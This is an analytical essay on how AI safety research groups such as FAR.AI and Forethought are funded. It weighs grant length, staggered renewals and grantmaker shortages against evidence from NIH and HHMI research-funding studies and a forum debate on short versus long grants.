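This pays for about three extra posts and the activities that go with them, so each extra post costs roughly $0.5 million until June 2027. A director can use these figures to time job offers. The existing plan is funded once donors have given $2.4 million. The group can make one more offer at $2.9 million, a second at $3.4 million and a third at $3.9 million. If donors stop at $3 million, the group will have made only the first of these offers, so nobody loses a job.

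Forethought did not say it would follow such a strict order. It expected to hire at least three researchers from a hiring round it had advertised in October, and perhaps more "depending in part on funding". It could also have chosen to grow before securing its funding for 2027. An extra $1 million would pay for either three more posts through 2026 or about two and a half more months for the original team.

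Waiting also risks losing candidates, since those who applied in October may have taken other jobs by the time the money arrives. Some of the expansion money was for visiting fellows, events and grants to other researchers, which are easier to postpone or cut than permanent posts. A group can start with these while it waits for enough money to make longer commitments.

Forethought does not appear to have published how much the appeal raised, so it is unclear which budget it could follow. SFF recommended $103,000 for Forethought in 2025, including $40,000 awarded early. The $103,000 is about 4 percent of the baseline request, and Forethought may already have counted it when calculating how much it needed.

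### Whether several funders make a group safer

FAR.AI's five supporters depend on fewer than five independent sources of money. Coefficient gets most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna. CSET called Open Philanthropy its main funder when announcing that the foundation's support would exceed $100 million from 2019 to 2025. CSET may have found other money since, but in those years a financial loss at Good Ventures could have affected both CSET and Coefficient. CSET does not list FAR.AI among the recipients in *Foundational Research Grants*, its programme for outside technical teams, and the size of FAR.AI's award is not public.

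Tallinn, who supplies SFF's money, and Schmidt Sciences have both given to the AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists them alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and two other foundations. FAR.AI therefore received money from both Tallinn and the Schmidts by two routes.

The size of each award matters more than these overlaps. The AI Safety Fund divided just over $5 million among 11 projects, an average of about $460,000. The 27 projects in Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) averaged about $370,000. If FAR.AI's awards were of similar size, its smaller supporters together gave less than a tenth of what Coefficient did. If Coefficient left, they could keep a few researchers employed, but not 30. Under Open Philanthropy's old aim of covering no more than half of a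 group's budget, FAR.AI would have had to raise about as much from other funders as it received from Coefficient.

Some of the smaller awards are also unlikely to continue for long. The AI Safety Fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The fund still had money but planned to spend it on narrow projects with urgent aims. Schmidt Sciences gave FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, a personal fellowship in November 2025, according to *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025). FAR.AI might lose that support if he left.

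Separate funders can still make the same decision if they rely on the same advice. Longview and Coefficient both evaluated Forethought and recommended it to donors they advise. This probably brought in donors who had no time to investigate it themselves. But if both advisers later lost confidence, Forethought could lose many of those donors at once.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that twelve evaluators, in three panels, formed their own estimates of how useful each extra dollar would be to each applicant. The fund averaged these estimates to create a simulated thirteenth evaluator, which accounted for $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000. No panel accounted for more than $170,000. FAR.AI's support therefore seems to have come from many moderately favourable opinions rather than from one enthusiast.

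Most of that award depended on other donors, however. SFF had already awarded $200,000 and promised the other $719,000 only as a match for outside donations. SFF introduced matching partly to make groups less dependent on one funder, and matching can do that when other donors respond. But it makes losses larger in a bad year. If the match is dollar for dollar, a group that raises $100,000 less than it needs to claim the full match ends up with $200,000 less in total.

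### Three grants that end together or apart

Separate funders also give less protection if their grants end in the same month. Suppose a group spends $2.25 million a year on nine people, has $0.75 million in reserves, and receives $0.75 million a year from each of three funders. The funders owe it $4.5 million whether all three grants have two years left or the grants have one, two and three years left.

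The table shows how much committed income the group has for the following two years. Each renewal lasts three years and arrives on time, except in the last row.

| When the director checks | All end together | End in different years |
|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | $4.5M | $3.75M |
| Start of year 2 | $2.25M | $3.75M |
| Start of year 3, renewals on time | $4.5M | $3.75M |
| Start of year 3, that year's renewals late | $0 | $2.25M |

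If the board wants to be able to pay everyone for two years, the group needs $4.5 million including reserves. If its grants all end on the same date, it has $5.25 million at the start of year one and can afford a tenth person. A year later it has only $3 million and shouldn't replace anyone who leaves. If the grants end on different dates, it has exactly $4.5 million each year, so it can replace people whenever they leave but needs new money to grow.

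The difference is greater when a renewal is late. If all three funders renew six months late, the group needs $1.125 million to keep everyone and runs out of reserves after four months. If only one grant is due for renewal, the same delay uses $375,000, half the reserves.

Staggering grants doesn't reduce the total loss if every funder is late in turn. Three separate six-month delays also cost $1.125 million. But they come a year apart, so the group has time between delays to raise money or leave a post empty.

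Staggering grants means the director has to win a renewal every year. It also makes the group more likely to have a grant up for renewal when a large funder stops making new awards, as Open Philanthropy did in November 2022. With a shared end date, either none or all of the group's budget would be up for renewal during such a pause. Most small groups could survive losing a third of their income much more easily than losing all of it, so staggering is usually better. A group can stagger its grants at the next renewal by asking one funder for two years and another for three.

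Different end dates help much less when the grants come from the same funder. FAR.AI's grants end in 2027 and 2028, which protects it from one slow renewal. If Coefficient decided in early 2027 to stop supporting FAR.AI, the later end date would give the researchers time to look for other funders, but they would still have to replace nearly all their funding.

### Plenty of money and few people to assess it

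FAR.AI and Forethought made their plans while funding for AI safety was growing very quickly. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. It also cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once the two companies go public. If a twentieth of the higher figure went to AI safety, the field would receive as much each year as it had in its whole history up to mid-2026. This forecast depends on share prices and on what newly rich people decide to support.

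Even money that funders already have can be slow to reach a group. Coefficient's grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that a staff shortage limits how much they give, and other major funders reported the same problem. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million, and possibly more than $100 million, in the first year. He says that if Coefficient doesn't fill a post, the money usually stays in an account for another year.

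A shortage of this kind may favour large groups. One award the size of FAR.AI's would make up nearly all of a new grantmaker's first $30 million. The grantmaker would need 12 or 13 investigations to reach the same total with grants the size of Forethought's baseline request. A smaller grant may be quicker to assess, but probably not 12 times quicker. A three-year award also saves the funder from investigating the same group every year.

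A small shortage of staff at a funder can cause long waits. Suppose a funder can assess ten applications a month but receives twelve. After a year, 24 applications are waiting, and a new applicant waits about ten weeks before anyone starts reading theirs. After two years the wait is almost five months. Even if the funder has enough money for every good application, a group waiting for a decision may be unable to tell a candidate whether there is a job.

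FAR.AI faces the same shortage in its own grant programme. It has $12 million to distribute but considers only researchers nominated by established experts, because it lacks the staff to assess more people. It plans to invite public applications, but until then good researchers unknown to those experts cannot apply.

Groups that already have a grant can misjudge their chances of renewal. Several grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they had tried to warn a group it was doing badly, but its leaders were still shocked when the grant wasn't renewed. A director who hears only vague encouragement should ask when the funder will decide and what might lead it to refuse. If the decision will come after the best candidates have to choose, the director can offer them a short fellowship funded with money already in hand, or let them take other jobs.

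## What studies of science and charity have found about grant length

There appears to be no controlled study of grant length in alignment research. MIRI, Lightcone and FAR.AI each grew or shrank under particular grants, but nobody can observe what the same group would have done with a longer or shorter grant. The best evidence comes from American universities, mostly biomedical laboratories, where economists can compare hundreds of research groups and follow their staff for years.

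### Longer awards and riskier research

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH, the US government's medical research funder, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Within four years he had strong results, NIH renewed his grant, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have come to "an abrupt end" if he had not had good results in time.

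Scientists who took the same gamble and lost don't get to tell such stories, so one success can't show whether short grants discourage risky work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for better evidence by comparing scientists who depended on NIH grants with scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large nonprofit. HHMI pays for researchers who stay at their own universities, where they typically run groups of 10 to 25 people. Its awards differed from NIH's standard project grant in several ways:

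| | NIH project grant | HHMI award |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length | Three years | Five years, usually renewed at least once |
| What it pays for | A particular project | A person, who can change projects |
| First renewal | As strict as later ones | Fairly lenient |
| If the funder refuses to renew | The money stops | Two more years of reduced support |
| Feedback | Limited | Detailed, from leading scientists |

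HHMI chooses people who are already very successful, so comparing them with average scientists would exaggerate the effect of the money. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 researchers whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes from five other charities. The prizes were worth much less, for example $60,000 a year for four years, so most winners still needed NIH grants. The HHMI researchers were still the more successful group before their appointment, with an average of 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1 percent for their year, against 3.7 for the prizewinners.

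To make the groups more alike, the economists estimated each scientist's probability of an HHMI appointment, *p*, from their earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, career stage and other characteristics. They then gave each prizewinner a weight proportional to:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

A prizewinner with a 50 percent chance of appointment therefore counted nine times as much as one with a 10 percent chance. The economists dropped 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI researchers and 348 prizewinners. In their preferred calculation, they compared the change in each group's output after the appointment date, so that lasting differences in talent would cancel out.

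By this measure, HHMI support raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, the number in the most-cited 5 percent by 55 percent, and the number in the top 1 percent by 97 percent. The 97 percent figure is the least certain. Its margin of error runs from about 23 to 215 percent, and a simpler before-and-after comparison gives 44 percent.

The HHMI researchers also failed more often. They published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than any paper from their earlier career. This suggests that they took more risks, since there would be little reason to expect more failures if HHMI had merely picked rising stars. The finding is weaker than the one on successes because the economists could not use their before-and-after method for it. When they instead counted papers in the least-cited quarter of the whole field, they found no clear difference.

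The two groups published at about the same rate for three years after the appointment, and the HHMI researchers pulled ahead only after four or five. HHMI's lenient first review gave them that time. HHMI ended 15.5 percent of appointments at that review, and how much a researcher had published made no measurable difference to the decision. At the second review, it ended 28 percent of the remaining appointments, and publication output mattered a great deal.

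It is impossible to tell how much of this was due to the length of the award, because HHMI researchers got everything in the right-hand column of the table at once. They also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. They spent less time applying for money too, averaging 3.2 applications for NIH's standard grant between 2003 and 2008, while the prizewinners averaged 5.1. HHMI gave three-year awards to assistant professors, five-year awards to associate professors and seven-year awards to full professors, so comparing awards of different lengths would mostly compare people at different stages of their careers.

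Prestige is probably a smaller problem. Azoulay and others found that the honour of an HHMI appointment brought few extra citations to papers the researchers had written beforehand. Selection is harder to rule out. Universities nominate the candidates, so adventurous scientists can't simply apply, but the judges may be good at spotting people who are about to try something new. Azoulay and colleagues still think the whole package of incentives explains most of the difference. That is plausible, but adding two years to an ordinary project grant wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

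### What professors would give up for an extra year

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) used hypothetical grants to separate the effect of a grant's length from other factors. They emailed about 132,000 professors at about 150 American universities and used the answers of 4,175 who did research. Each professor imagined receiving a randomly chosen amount, between $100,000 and $2 million, to spend on any research over a randomly chosen period of two to ten years. The professor then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five, such as taking on riskier projects or working faster.

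Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure and so would keep their jobs if a project failed. Professors without tenure may have to find another job before a ten-year grant runs out, and they need successful papers to get one. Longer grants also made all professors less concerned with speed. Larger grants led them to expand existing projects, while smaller grants were more likely to lead them in new directions.

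All these effects were small. A realistic change to a grant, such as lengthening it from five years to six, would alter the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Just over half chose riskier projects whatever grant they were offered.

In a second exercise, Myers and Tham estimated how professors would trade money against time. On average, the value they placed on a grant of amount *A* lasting *D* years was roughly proportional to:

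*A*^0.8 × *D*^0.2

A 1 percent increase in the amount was therefore worth about four times as much to them as a 1 percent increase in length. Suppose a professor has $1 million to spend over five years and can have a sixth year in exchange for a smaller sum. The two grants are equally attractive when the smaller one is worth:

$1M × (5 ÷ 6)^0.25 ≈ $955,000

The professor would give up about $45,000 for the extra year, which is close to the survey's average of $50,000.

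The extra year in this exercise only gives the professor longer to spend the same amount of money, whereas a real grant that lasts a year longer is usually worth about $500,000 more. The survey therefore measured the value of a later deadline, which matters less than another year of salaries.

Only 3.3 percent of the professors who received the email completed the survey. Those who did were similar to the rest in funding and publications, and Myers and Tham sent reminders and rewards to randomly chosen people to help correct for differences that couldn't be observed. But professors may behave differently with a real grant than with an imaginary one. HHMI's researchers, who had years to change direction, changed much more than the survey would predict, but they also had more money, better feedback and, in most cases, tenure or a good chance of it.

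### When the money arrives late

Groups with shorter grants also have to renew them more often, and each renewal can leave a gap in funding even if the funder approves it. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines NIH grants that came up for renewal between 2005 and 2018 and were renewed. About a fifth of the laboratories went more than 30 days without the new money, and half of those gaps lasted 88 days or more.

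The economists used payment records from 33 universities to find everyone who worked in these laboratories, then followed them through tax and census data. They compared people whose laboratory had a gap with people whose laboratory did not. Their main sample was about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that depended on a single large NIH grant. A typical laboratory had about eight people, including the professor in charge.

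After a gap in funding, people in these laboratories were three percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, and the difference lasted for at least five years. The difference was six points for doctoral students and postdocs. About half of the extra people without American jobs had left the country, and most of them published less or stopped publishing. People who kept working in the United States after a gap earned 20 percent less than similar people whose funding had continued. The professors in charge suffered no measurable harm.

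People in laboratories with a gap also left their universities sooner. Right after the gap, the share still working at a university was five percentage points lower than in the other laboratories. The difference disappeared within about two years, since most junior researchers eventually move on. If each laboratory has eight people, five points means that roughly two in every five laboratories with a gap lost one extra person right away. That person may be the only one who knows how to run a particular experiment.

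Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than gaps of one to three months. Tham and colleagues concluded that laboratories could not cover even a short interruption. Another reason may be that people start looking for work before the money runs out, because nobody can tell them whether or when more will arrive. One professor told the economists about a technician who took another job before the renewal came through. At another professor's university, a union contract required the laboratory to warn staff six months ahead if it had not secured their funding.

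People in laboratories with two or more large NIH grants were unaffected by a gap in one of them, because the professor could move their salaries to another grant until the money came. These laboratories were also about twice as large and had more than twice the NIH funding, so some of the protection may have come from their size.

A gap was much more likely if NIH rejected the first renewal application and the professor had to apply again, so laboratories with gaps differed from the others in at least one way. But the results barely changed when the economists accounted for the number of attempts, and the two groups had been doing equally well before their grants ran out. A more important limit is that the study measured interruptions and did not compare long grants with short ones.

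The figures can still give a rough idea of what longer grants would prevent. Over 15 years, a laboratory on three-year grants has to renew four times, and one on five-year grants only twice. If each renewal succeeds but has a 20 percent chance of arriving late, the chance of at least one gap is:

Three-year grants: 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59 percent

Five-year grants: 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent

Tham and colleagues used tax records to see what had happened to people, but research on charities outside science more often relies on what the charities report about themselves. Examples include research on the Ford Foundation's BUILD programme, which made five-year grants, and the Center for Effective Philanthropy's studies of multi-year general support and of the very large gifts made by the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. A charity's director can say fairly reliably whether such a grant paid for new staff or larger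 reserves, and financial records can confirm it. But the director can only guess how much the charity would have achieved on yearly grants, and has a reason to sound pleased if the funder might give again. Studies that ask only recipients also leave out similar charities that got nothing, so they lack a comparison group like the one Azoulay and colleagues built.

### What paying in advance did to new NIH grants

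NIH has long made multi-year grants but paid for each year out of that year's budget. When a budget year begins, about three quarters of its grant money is already promised to earlier projects, according to Jeremy Berg's *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*. Berg used to run one of NIH's institutes and has criticized the agency's recent move towards paying whole grants upfront.

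A simplified agency shows why the change is painful. Suppose it has $160 million a year, and each of its grants costs $1 million a year for four years. It has been starting 40 grants a year. It now decides to pay for all four years of every new grant at once:

| | Owed on old grants | Left for new grants | New grants | Projects running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $120M | $40M | 40 | 160 |
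| Year 1 | $120M | $40M | 10 | 130 |
| Year 2 | $80M | $80M | 20 | 110 |
| Year 3 | $40M | $120M | 30 | 100 |
| Year 4 | None | $160M | 40 | 100 |

By the fourth year the agency is again starting 40 grants a year, though the number of running projects doesn't fully recover until the seventh. In the meantime it has started 60 fewer grants, which would have cost $240 million, exactly the amount it still owed on its old grants when it made the change. It has paid off that debt with money that would otherwise have gone to the researchers who would have won those 60 grants.

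NIH made a partial version of this change. From June 2025 it had to spend half of its remaining money for new and renewed research project grants on awards that it paid in full. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) gives the results for the year that ended that September:

| Research project grants | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 55,418 | 62,592 |
| New and renewed grants | 10,265 | 8,161 |
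| Success rate | 18.5% | 13.0% |
| Total spending | $25.7B | $26.5B |

NIH spent 3 percent more than in 2024 but made a fifth fewer new awards. The success rate fell partly because applications rose by 13 percent, which would have lowered it to 16.4 percent even if NIH had made as many awards as in 2024. The drop in awards caused the larger part of the fall, from 16.4 to 13 percent, and NIH thinks that paying more grants in advance was probably part of the reason for that drop.

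The number of early-stage investigators with a standard NIH grant or its equivalent also fell, from 1,423 to 1,144, and NIH (2026) again named the new rule as a likely cause. Joshua Jacobs, an engineer at Columbia University, told The Transmitter that his proposal had a score that would surely have won funding in earlier years. He did not know whether to close his existing projects or write more applications.

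Congress then passed a law in February 2026 that restricted payment in advance to roughly its 2025 level for the rest of the budget year. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) estimates that the share of new and renewed research project grants paid in advance rose from 10 percent in 2024 to 25 percent in 2025, then slipped to 22 percent in 2026. Counting every type of grant, NIH made 19 percent fewer new and renewed awards in 2025 than in 2024. In 2026 it made 15,680, only 2 percent fewer than in 2024. In October 2026 NIH (2026) announced a record number of grants to early-career researchers.

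The simplified agency would lead us to expect some of this recovery, because a grant that NIH paid in full in 2025 needed no more money in 2026. In January 2026 Berg calculated that the 2025 payments would free enough money for about 600 extra awards that year, but that continuing the practice at the same level would reduce awards by about 970. The final count doesn't show whether he was right, because it covers more kinds of grant than his forecast and nobody knows how many awards NIH would otherwise have made.

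The total number of awards, including yearly payments on existing grants, has kept falling, from about 64,000 in 2024 to 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026. This is partly because of how NIH counts awards, since a four-year grant paid in advance appears once instead of four times. But the projects that NIH did not start in 2025 are also missing from the counts for later years.

The yearly totals hide long delays. By the end of March 2026, halfway through the budget year and after a six-week government shutdown, NIH had made 54 percent fewer new and renewed awards than by the same date two years earlier. It caught up over the summer. Tham and colleagues' findings suggest that, in a laboratory with one grant, such a delay can drive people away even if the award eventually comes.

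Payment in advance gave NIH researchers little extra security, because NIH pays the later years of an existing grant 98 or 99 percent of the time, according to Berg. Researchers paid in advance can spend the money faster, but they must still send NIH a progress report every year, as AAMC points out. Payment in advance matters much more when the funder itself might fail, as the FTX Future Fund did.

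### How far the findings apply to small alignment groups

The study of funding gaps is the most relevant to small alignment groups. The laboratories it covered were about the same size, spent most of their money on people and often relied on one large grant. An alignment group might lose more people than these laboratories did, because its researchers can often move to an AI company at much higher pay. Researchers who left would therefore be less likely than the laboratories' staff to end up without work or on a lower salary.

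The finding that a second grant protected laboratories is also relevant to alignment groups. But both grants came from NIH, so they could not have protected a laboratory if NIH had stopped funding its field. FAR.AI's several grants from Coefficient Giving have the same limitation.

The HHMI results apply less directly. They concern some of the country's most accomplished biologists, most of them near or past tenure, whereas an alignment group may employ people just out of a doctorate. The benefits also took four or five years to appear, which is longer than nearly all alignment grants last. They might come sooner in alignment, because research on AI models can produce results faster than experiments on mice. Even so, a funder that compared its long-term grantees with others after three years might wrongly conclude that the longer grants had achieved nothing.

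Researchers in a fast-moving field have more reason to want the freedom to change projects that HHMI gives. A five-year grant for one method could outlast the AI models that method was meant for. Five years of general support would let the group switch methods, as HHMI's researchers could. Three years of general support may well encourage more exploration than five years tied to a plan, though nobody has tested this.

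Professors' willingness to trade grant length against money is of very little use to a small group as a guide, because universities pay most of professors' salaries. If the ten-person group from earlier had to make a two-year, $5 million grant last for three years, the money would support fewer than seven people. The finding that longer grants made only tenured professors bolder may carry over. Few people at independent alignment groups have anything like tenure, so a funder that wants them to take risks may also have to promise that they won't lose the next grant because of an honest failure.

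Suppose a funder randomly assigned alignment research groups to one of two grant lengths, and 8 percent of staff left research under one length and 11 percent under the other, a difference as large as the one Tham and colleagues found. Detecting that difference would require about 1,500 people on each length, or nearly 400 groups of eight in all. A smaller trial could still detect large effects on hiring or on how much time directors spend raising money.

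NIH's experience is a warning mainly for funders with flat budgets. Berg estimated that a 4 percent larger budget, on top of inflation, would have let NIH keep paying in advance at the 2025 level without reducing the number of new grants. Coefficient Giving plans to more than double its spending on AI safety in 2026, so it could pay many multi-year grants in full and still start more of them than the year before.

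## Should grants be longer? The case for commitment and the case for flexibility

Around August 2023, Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, which he had founded, whether funders should support people for two to five years at a time. He had heard of people and groups with strong track records who still applied for money every year, because funders had refused them longer grants or they expected a refusal. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) told established organisations to apply once a year unless they had a significant reason to apply more often. Individuals usually got about 12 months of funding, however capable they were. Open Philanthropy seemed to fund even the largest organisations for only two to four years at a time.

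LTFF's grants were short partly because it used them to try people out. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, a public question session from December 2020, Adam Gleave, then one of its managers and later the chief executive of FAR.AI, said that many of its grants to individuals were for one-off projects or for changing fields. The fund renewed some grants but tended to set a higher bar for renewals than for first grants, because it knowingly took on projects that would probably fail and did not want to fund the failures twice. Habryka, another manager, who runs Lightcone, said the fund also lacked the money and staff to support groups for long. Three groups at $500,000 a year would have taken almost its whole budget.

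LTFF is now closing. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), its managers have other work they think is more valuable, and many more funders make similar grants now than when the fund began in 2017. The fund made over 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. The average grant was about $43,000, which would pay a researcher on $100,000 a year for about five months. Carey's question still matters to many researchers because a successor will also make small grants, typically below $150,000 and mostly to projects that are just starting (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, 2026).

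### What yearly applications cost

Carey argued that longer grants would save time for applicants and evaluators and let people plan further ahead. He thought the greatest benefit would be job security, which people value more as they get older or have children. Grantmakers may overlook this because they usually have permanent jobs. He added that security might cost a funder less than better pay or offices. Some grantees had gone years without a refusal and would probably return any money they didn't need, but still had to apply every year.

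Applying for a grant takes applicants fairly little time. If each application takes 20 hours, as a typical Coefficient Giving investigation does, then applying once instead of three times saves 40 hours over three years, less than 1 percent of one researcher's working time. Funders may save more. In a reply under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) explained that some groups Coefficient rates highly are short of money because they are waiting for someone to investigate their renewal. Another Coefficient grantmaker pointed out that some renewals take very little time, while in others the grantmaker uses the investigation to advise the group on its strategy or help it find key staff. A funder that makes longer grants could still give this help, but it would have to make time for it without a renewal deadline.

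The timing of applications causes more trouble. One commenter in Carey's thread noted that people must apply many months before they need the money, so someone on a one-year grant needs results to show after about six months. LTFF's website promised a reply within eight weeks. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023) reported a median response time of 29 days but an average of about two months, so some applicants waited far longer. Carey complained there that the fund missed its own deadlines and that applicants might have to send several emails to learn what was happening. Caleb Parikh, who led the project that housed the fund, replied that he had heard similar complaints about every established funder in the field. Habryka blamed the delays on a roughly fivefold rise in applications.

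There is some evidence that insecure funding drives people away. S.E. Montgomery, a former grantee, wrote in Carey's thread that it was "a huge reason" for moving to other work. Jackson Wagner asked in *Grantees* whether people on yearly grants really meant to keep winning them for the rest of their careers. James Herbert relayed an early employee's account that about five years of starting money had transformed the ability of the Good Food Institute's Indian branch to carry out its plans. These are individual stories, and people who want longer grants are more likely to join such a discussion.

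*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* draws on interviews with senior people who test and check AI systems, and argues that experienced candidates with families and mortgages almost always rule out an employer with less than two years of funding. Even start-ups, which are not known for job security, usually raise enough for 18 to 24 months. If this is right, a funder that makes only one-year grants will see few of these candidates among its applicants, and may conclude that they are not interested in the work.

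### The case for keeping grants short

In the main objection in the thread, a commenter named Austin argued that if a funder gives $300,000 to one senior person for three years, it can't use the money for a better newcomer in the second or third year. People who already have grants naturally favor longer ones, but the newcomers who would lose out are not yet taking part in the discussion.

Montgomery replied that one-year grants also exclude good people who need more security. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on whom the funder wants to attract. A recent graduate can often accept a one-year grant, but a 40-year-old engineer with two children may not even apply. Carey accepted that one year was reasonable for people early in their careers, who change projects more often, but thought it hard to justify for people and groups with a significant track record.

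Austin also pointed out that many funders don't hold several years of funding in reserve. LTFF and Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, raised money to spend over the following year, and their donors criticised them if they seemed to be holding on to it. Donors also change their minds, and Austin had recently moved his own giving from global health to other causes. Herbert said that the Centre for Effective Altruism's programme for local groups briefly offered two-year renewals but dropped them because its own funding was uncertain. Montgomery thought that funders could offer longer grants if they explained the change to their donors.

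A fund in this position can still make a three-year grant by paying it all at once. With $3 million, it could support 30 researchers for one year at $100,000 each, or ten for three years, which would leave 20 people without support in the first year. If the fund instead promises yearly payments from money it hasn't raised, the researcher can't be sure of receiving them. LTFF's closure illustrates the risk. If LTFF had promised someone three yearly payments starting in 2025, it would have needed to set money aside for the 2027 payment or find another organisation to make it.

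The third argument was about incentives. Austin observed that the places with the most job security, such as governments, universities and large technology companies, seemed to be the least productive per person. Montgomery asked for evidence and cited research finding that insecurity harms productivity and health. Austin's comparison is weak, because these employers differ from small research groups in many other ways and large technology companies earn a lot per employee. The HHMI study, in which researchers with more security did better, is better evidence, but it offers little evidence about how security would affect an average grantee.

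Austin noted that American companies can usually dismiss people at any time, which allows workers to move to where they are most useful. A commenter called Larks replied that a one-year contract legally gives a worker about 50 weeks more security than a job with two weeks' notice, yet many people prefer the job. Carey's explanation was that an employee is more likely to still have an income several years later and doesn't have to apply for it. Suppose that a grantee has an 85 percent chance of winning each yearly renewal, and an employee has a 95 percent chance of keeping their job each year:

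Grantee, after three renewals: 0.85³ = 61 percent

Employee, after three years: 0.95³ = 86 percent

Larks's point suggests that how often a funder renews grants may matter more to researchers than the length of any one grant. A one-year grant from a funder that almost always renews good work could feel safer than a two-year grant from one that rarely does. However, a group's board can't count a likely renewal as committed income.

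### What it is worth to decide later

Option value is the strongest reason for a funder to prefer short grants. Suppose a group costs $1 million a year. It has a 60 percent chance of proving strong, with work worth 2 units a year, and a 40 percent chance of proving weak, with work worth 0.5 units a year. The funder learns which it is at the end of the first year. Any other use of $1 million is worth 1 unit.

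In a year when nobody knows which kind of group it is, the expected value is:

(0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 1.4

A three-year commitment is worth three times this, or 4.2. If the funder decides each year instead, it keeps a strong group and moves a weak group's money elsewhere. The second and third years are then each worth:

(0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 1) = 1.6

Yearly renewal is therefore worth 1.4 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 4.6. The extra 0.4 comes entirely from the chance to stop funding a weak group.

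But this calculation assumes that people work equally well under both arrangements. Of the 4.6 units, the group produces 3.8 and the funder's other projects produce 0.8. If insecurity reduces the group's output by about 10.5 percent, or 0.4 units, the funder gains nothing from yearly renewal. A group of ten could easily lose that much if two members spent half their time applying for jobs or grants, or if it failed to hire one good researcher.

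The answer also depends heavily on how much the funder already knows:

| Chance that the group is strong | Three-year commitment | Yearly renewal | Gain from yearly renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.85 | 3.55 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 4.20 | 4.60 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 5.55 | 5.65 | 0.10 |

For the group with a 90 percent chance, insecurity cancels the gain if it reduces output by only about 2 percent. This supports Carey's distinction between beginners and people with a track record. A funder learns much more from a new group's first year than from a trusted group's eighth.

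Among other things, the example leaves out the chance that the funder misjudges the group after a year. If the funder is wrong about one group in four, dropping some strong ones and keeping some weak ones, yearly renewal is worth 4.2, the same as the commitment. That error rate is realistic for research that few people can assess. Open Philanthropy, for example, became much more positive about MIRI's work within about a year.

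The example also assumes that the funder can move money immediately, which a shortage of grantmakers can prevent. If a weak group's money sits unused throughout year two, the three-year value of yearly renewal again falls to 4.2, although the funder still has the money. It also omits the possibility that a long commitment would let a strong group attempt harder projects and achieve more, which would raise the value of commitment above 4.2.

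### Who will pay for early failure

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso, who also co-wrote the HHMI comparison, modeled mathematically how to encourage people to try new methods. In the model, a worker can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, or a new one whose chance can be learned only by trying it. Manso found that the best way to encourage the new method is to tolerate early failure, or sometimes even reward it, and to pay well for later success.

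Suppose a researcher's familiar method produces a good result in half of all years. A new method has a 40 percent chance of working. If it works in the first year, it will work in the second too, and if it fails, the researcher can go back to the familiar one. The chance of having a good result to show depends on when the funder looks:

| | Familiar method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Good result in year one | 50% | 40% |
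| Good result in year two | 50% | 70% |

A researcher who needs a good result after one year to keep their job should choose the familiar method. If the funder promises two years and judges the second year's results, the researcher should try the new method. The new method also produces more good results on average over the two years, 1.1 against 1.0, so the early review leaves the funder with fewer good results.

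A commenter called rime made the related argument in Carey's thread that people's most useful work may be hard to explain to a funder. If a project must be in the top tenth both for impact and for how easily a funder can understand it, and the two are unrelated, only one in a hundred qualifies. Rime suggested giving some people several years of basic income so that they could choose projects on impact alone. This would help only if the funder could identify the right people, which may be almost as hard as identifying the right projects.

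However, investors who commit to tolerating failure may choose less radical projects, as the economists Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf showed in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (2013). The right to stop funding a project is most valuable when the project will probably fail, so a patient investor gives up the most by backing such a project. If every investor offers patience to attract the best founders, the most radical projects may get no funding.

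A funder that must commit for three years expects 2.85 units from the group with a 30 percent chance of being strong. It could get 3 elsewhere, so it refuses. A funder that can stop after a year expects 3.55, so it makes the grant. If all funders adopted three-year minimums, established groups would become more secure, but some new groups would never start.

A funder can draw on both models by judging the researcher separately from the project. It can end a failed project but promise to consider the researcher's next idea fairly, or pay for six months to develop one. LTFF did only the first of these, by setting a higher bar for renewals. Its successor says it will tolerate failure, but mainly means that it expects most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. Researchers who need to know whether they can apply again after an honest failure would have to ask.

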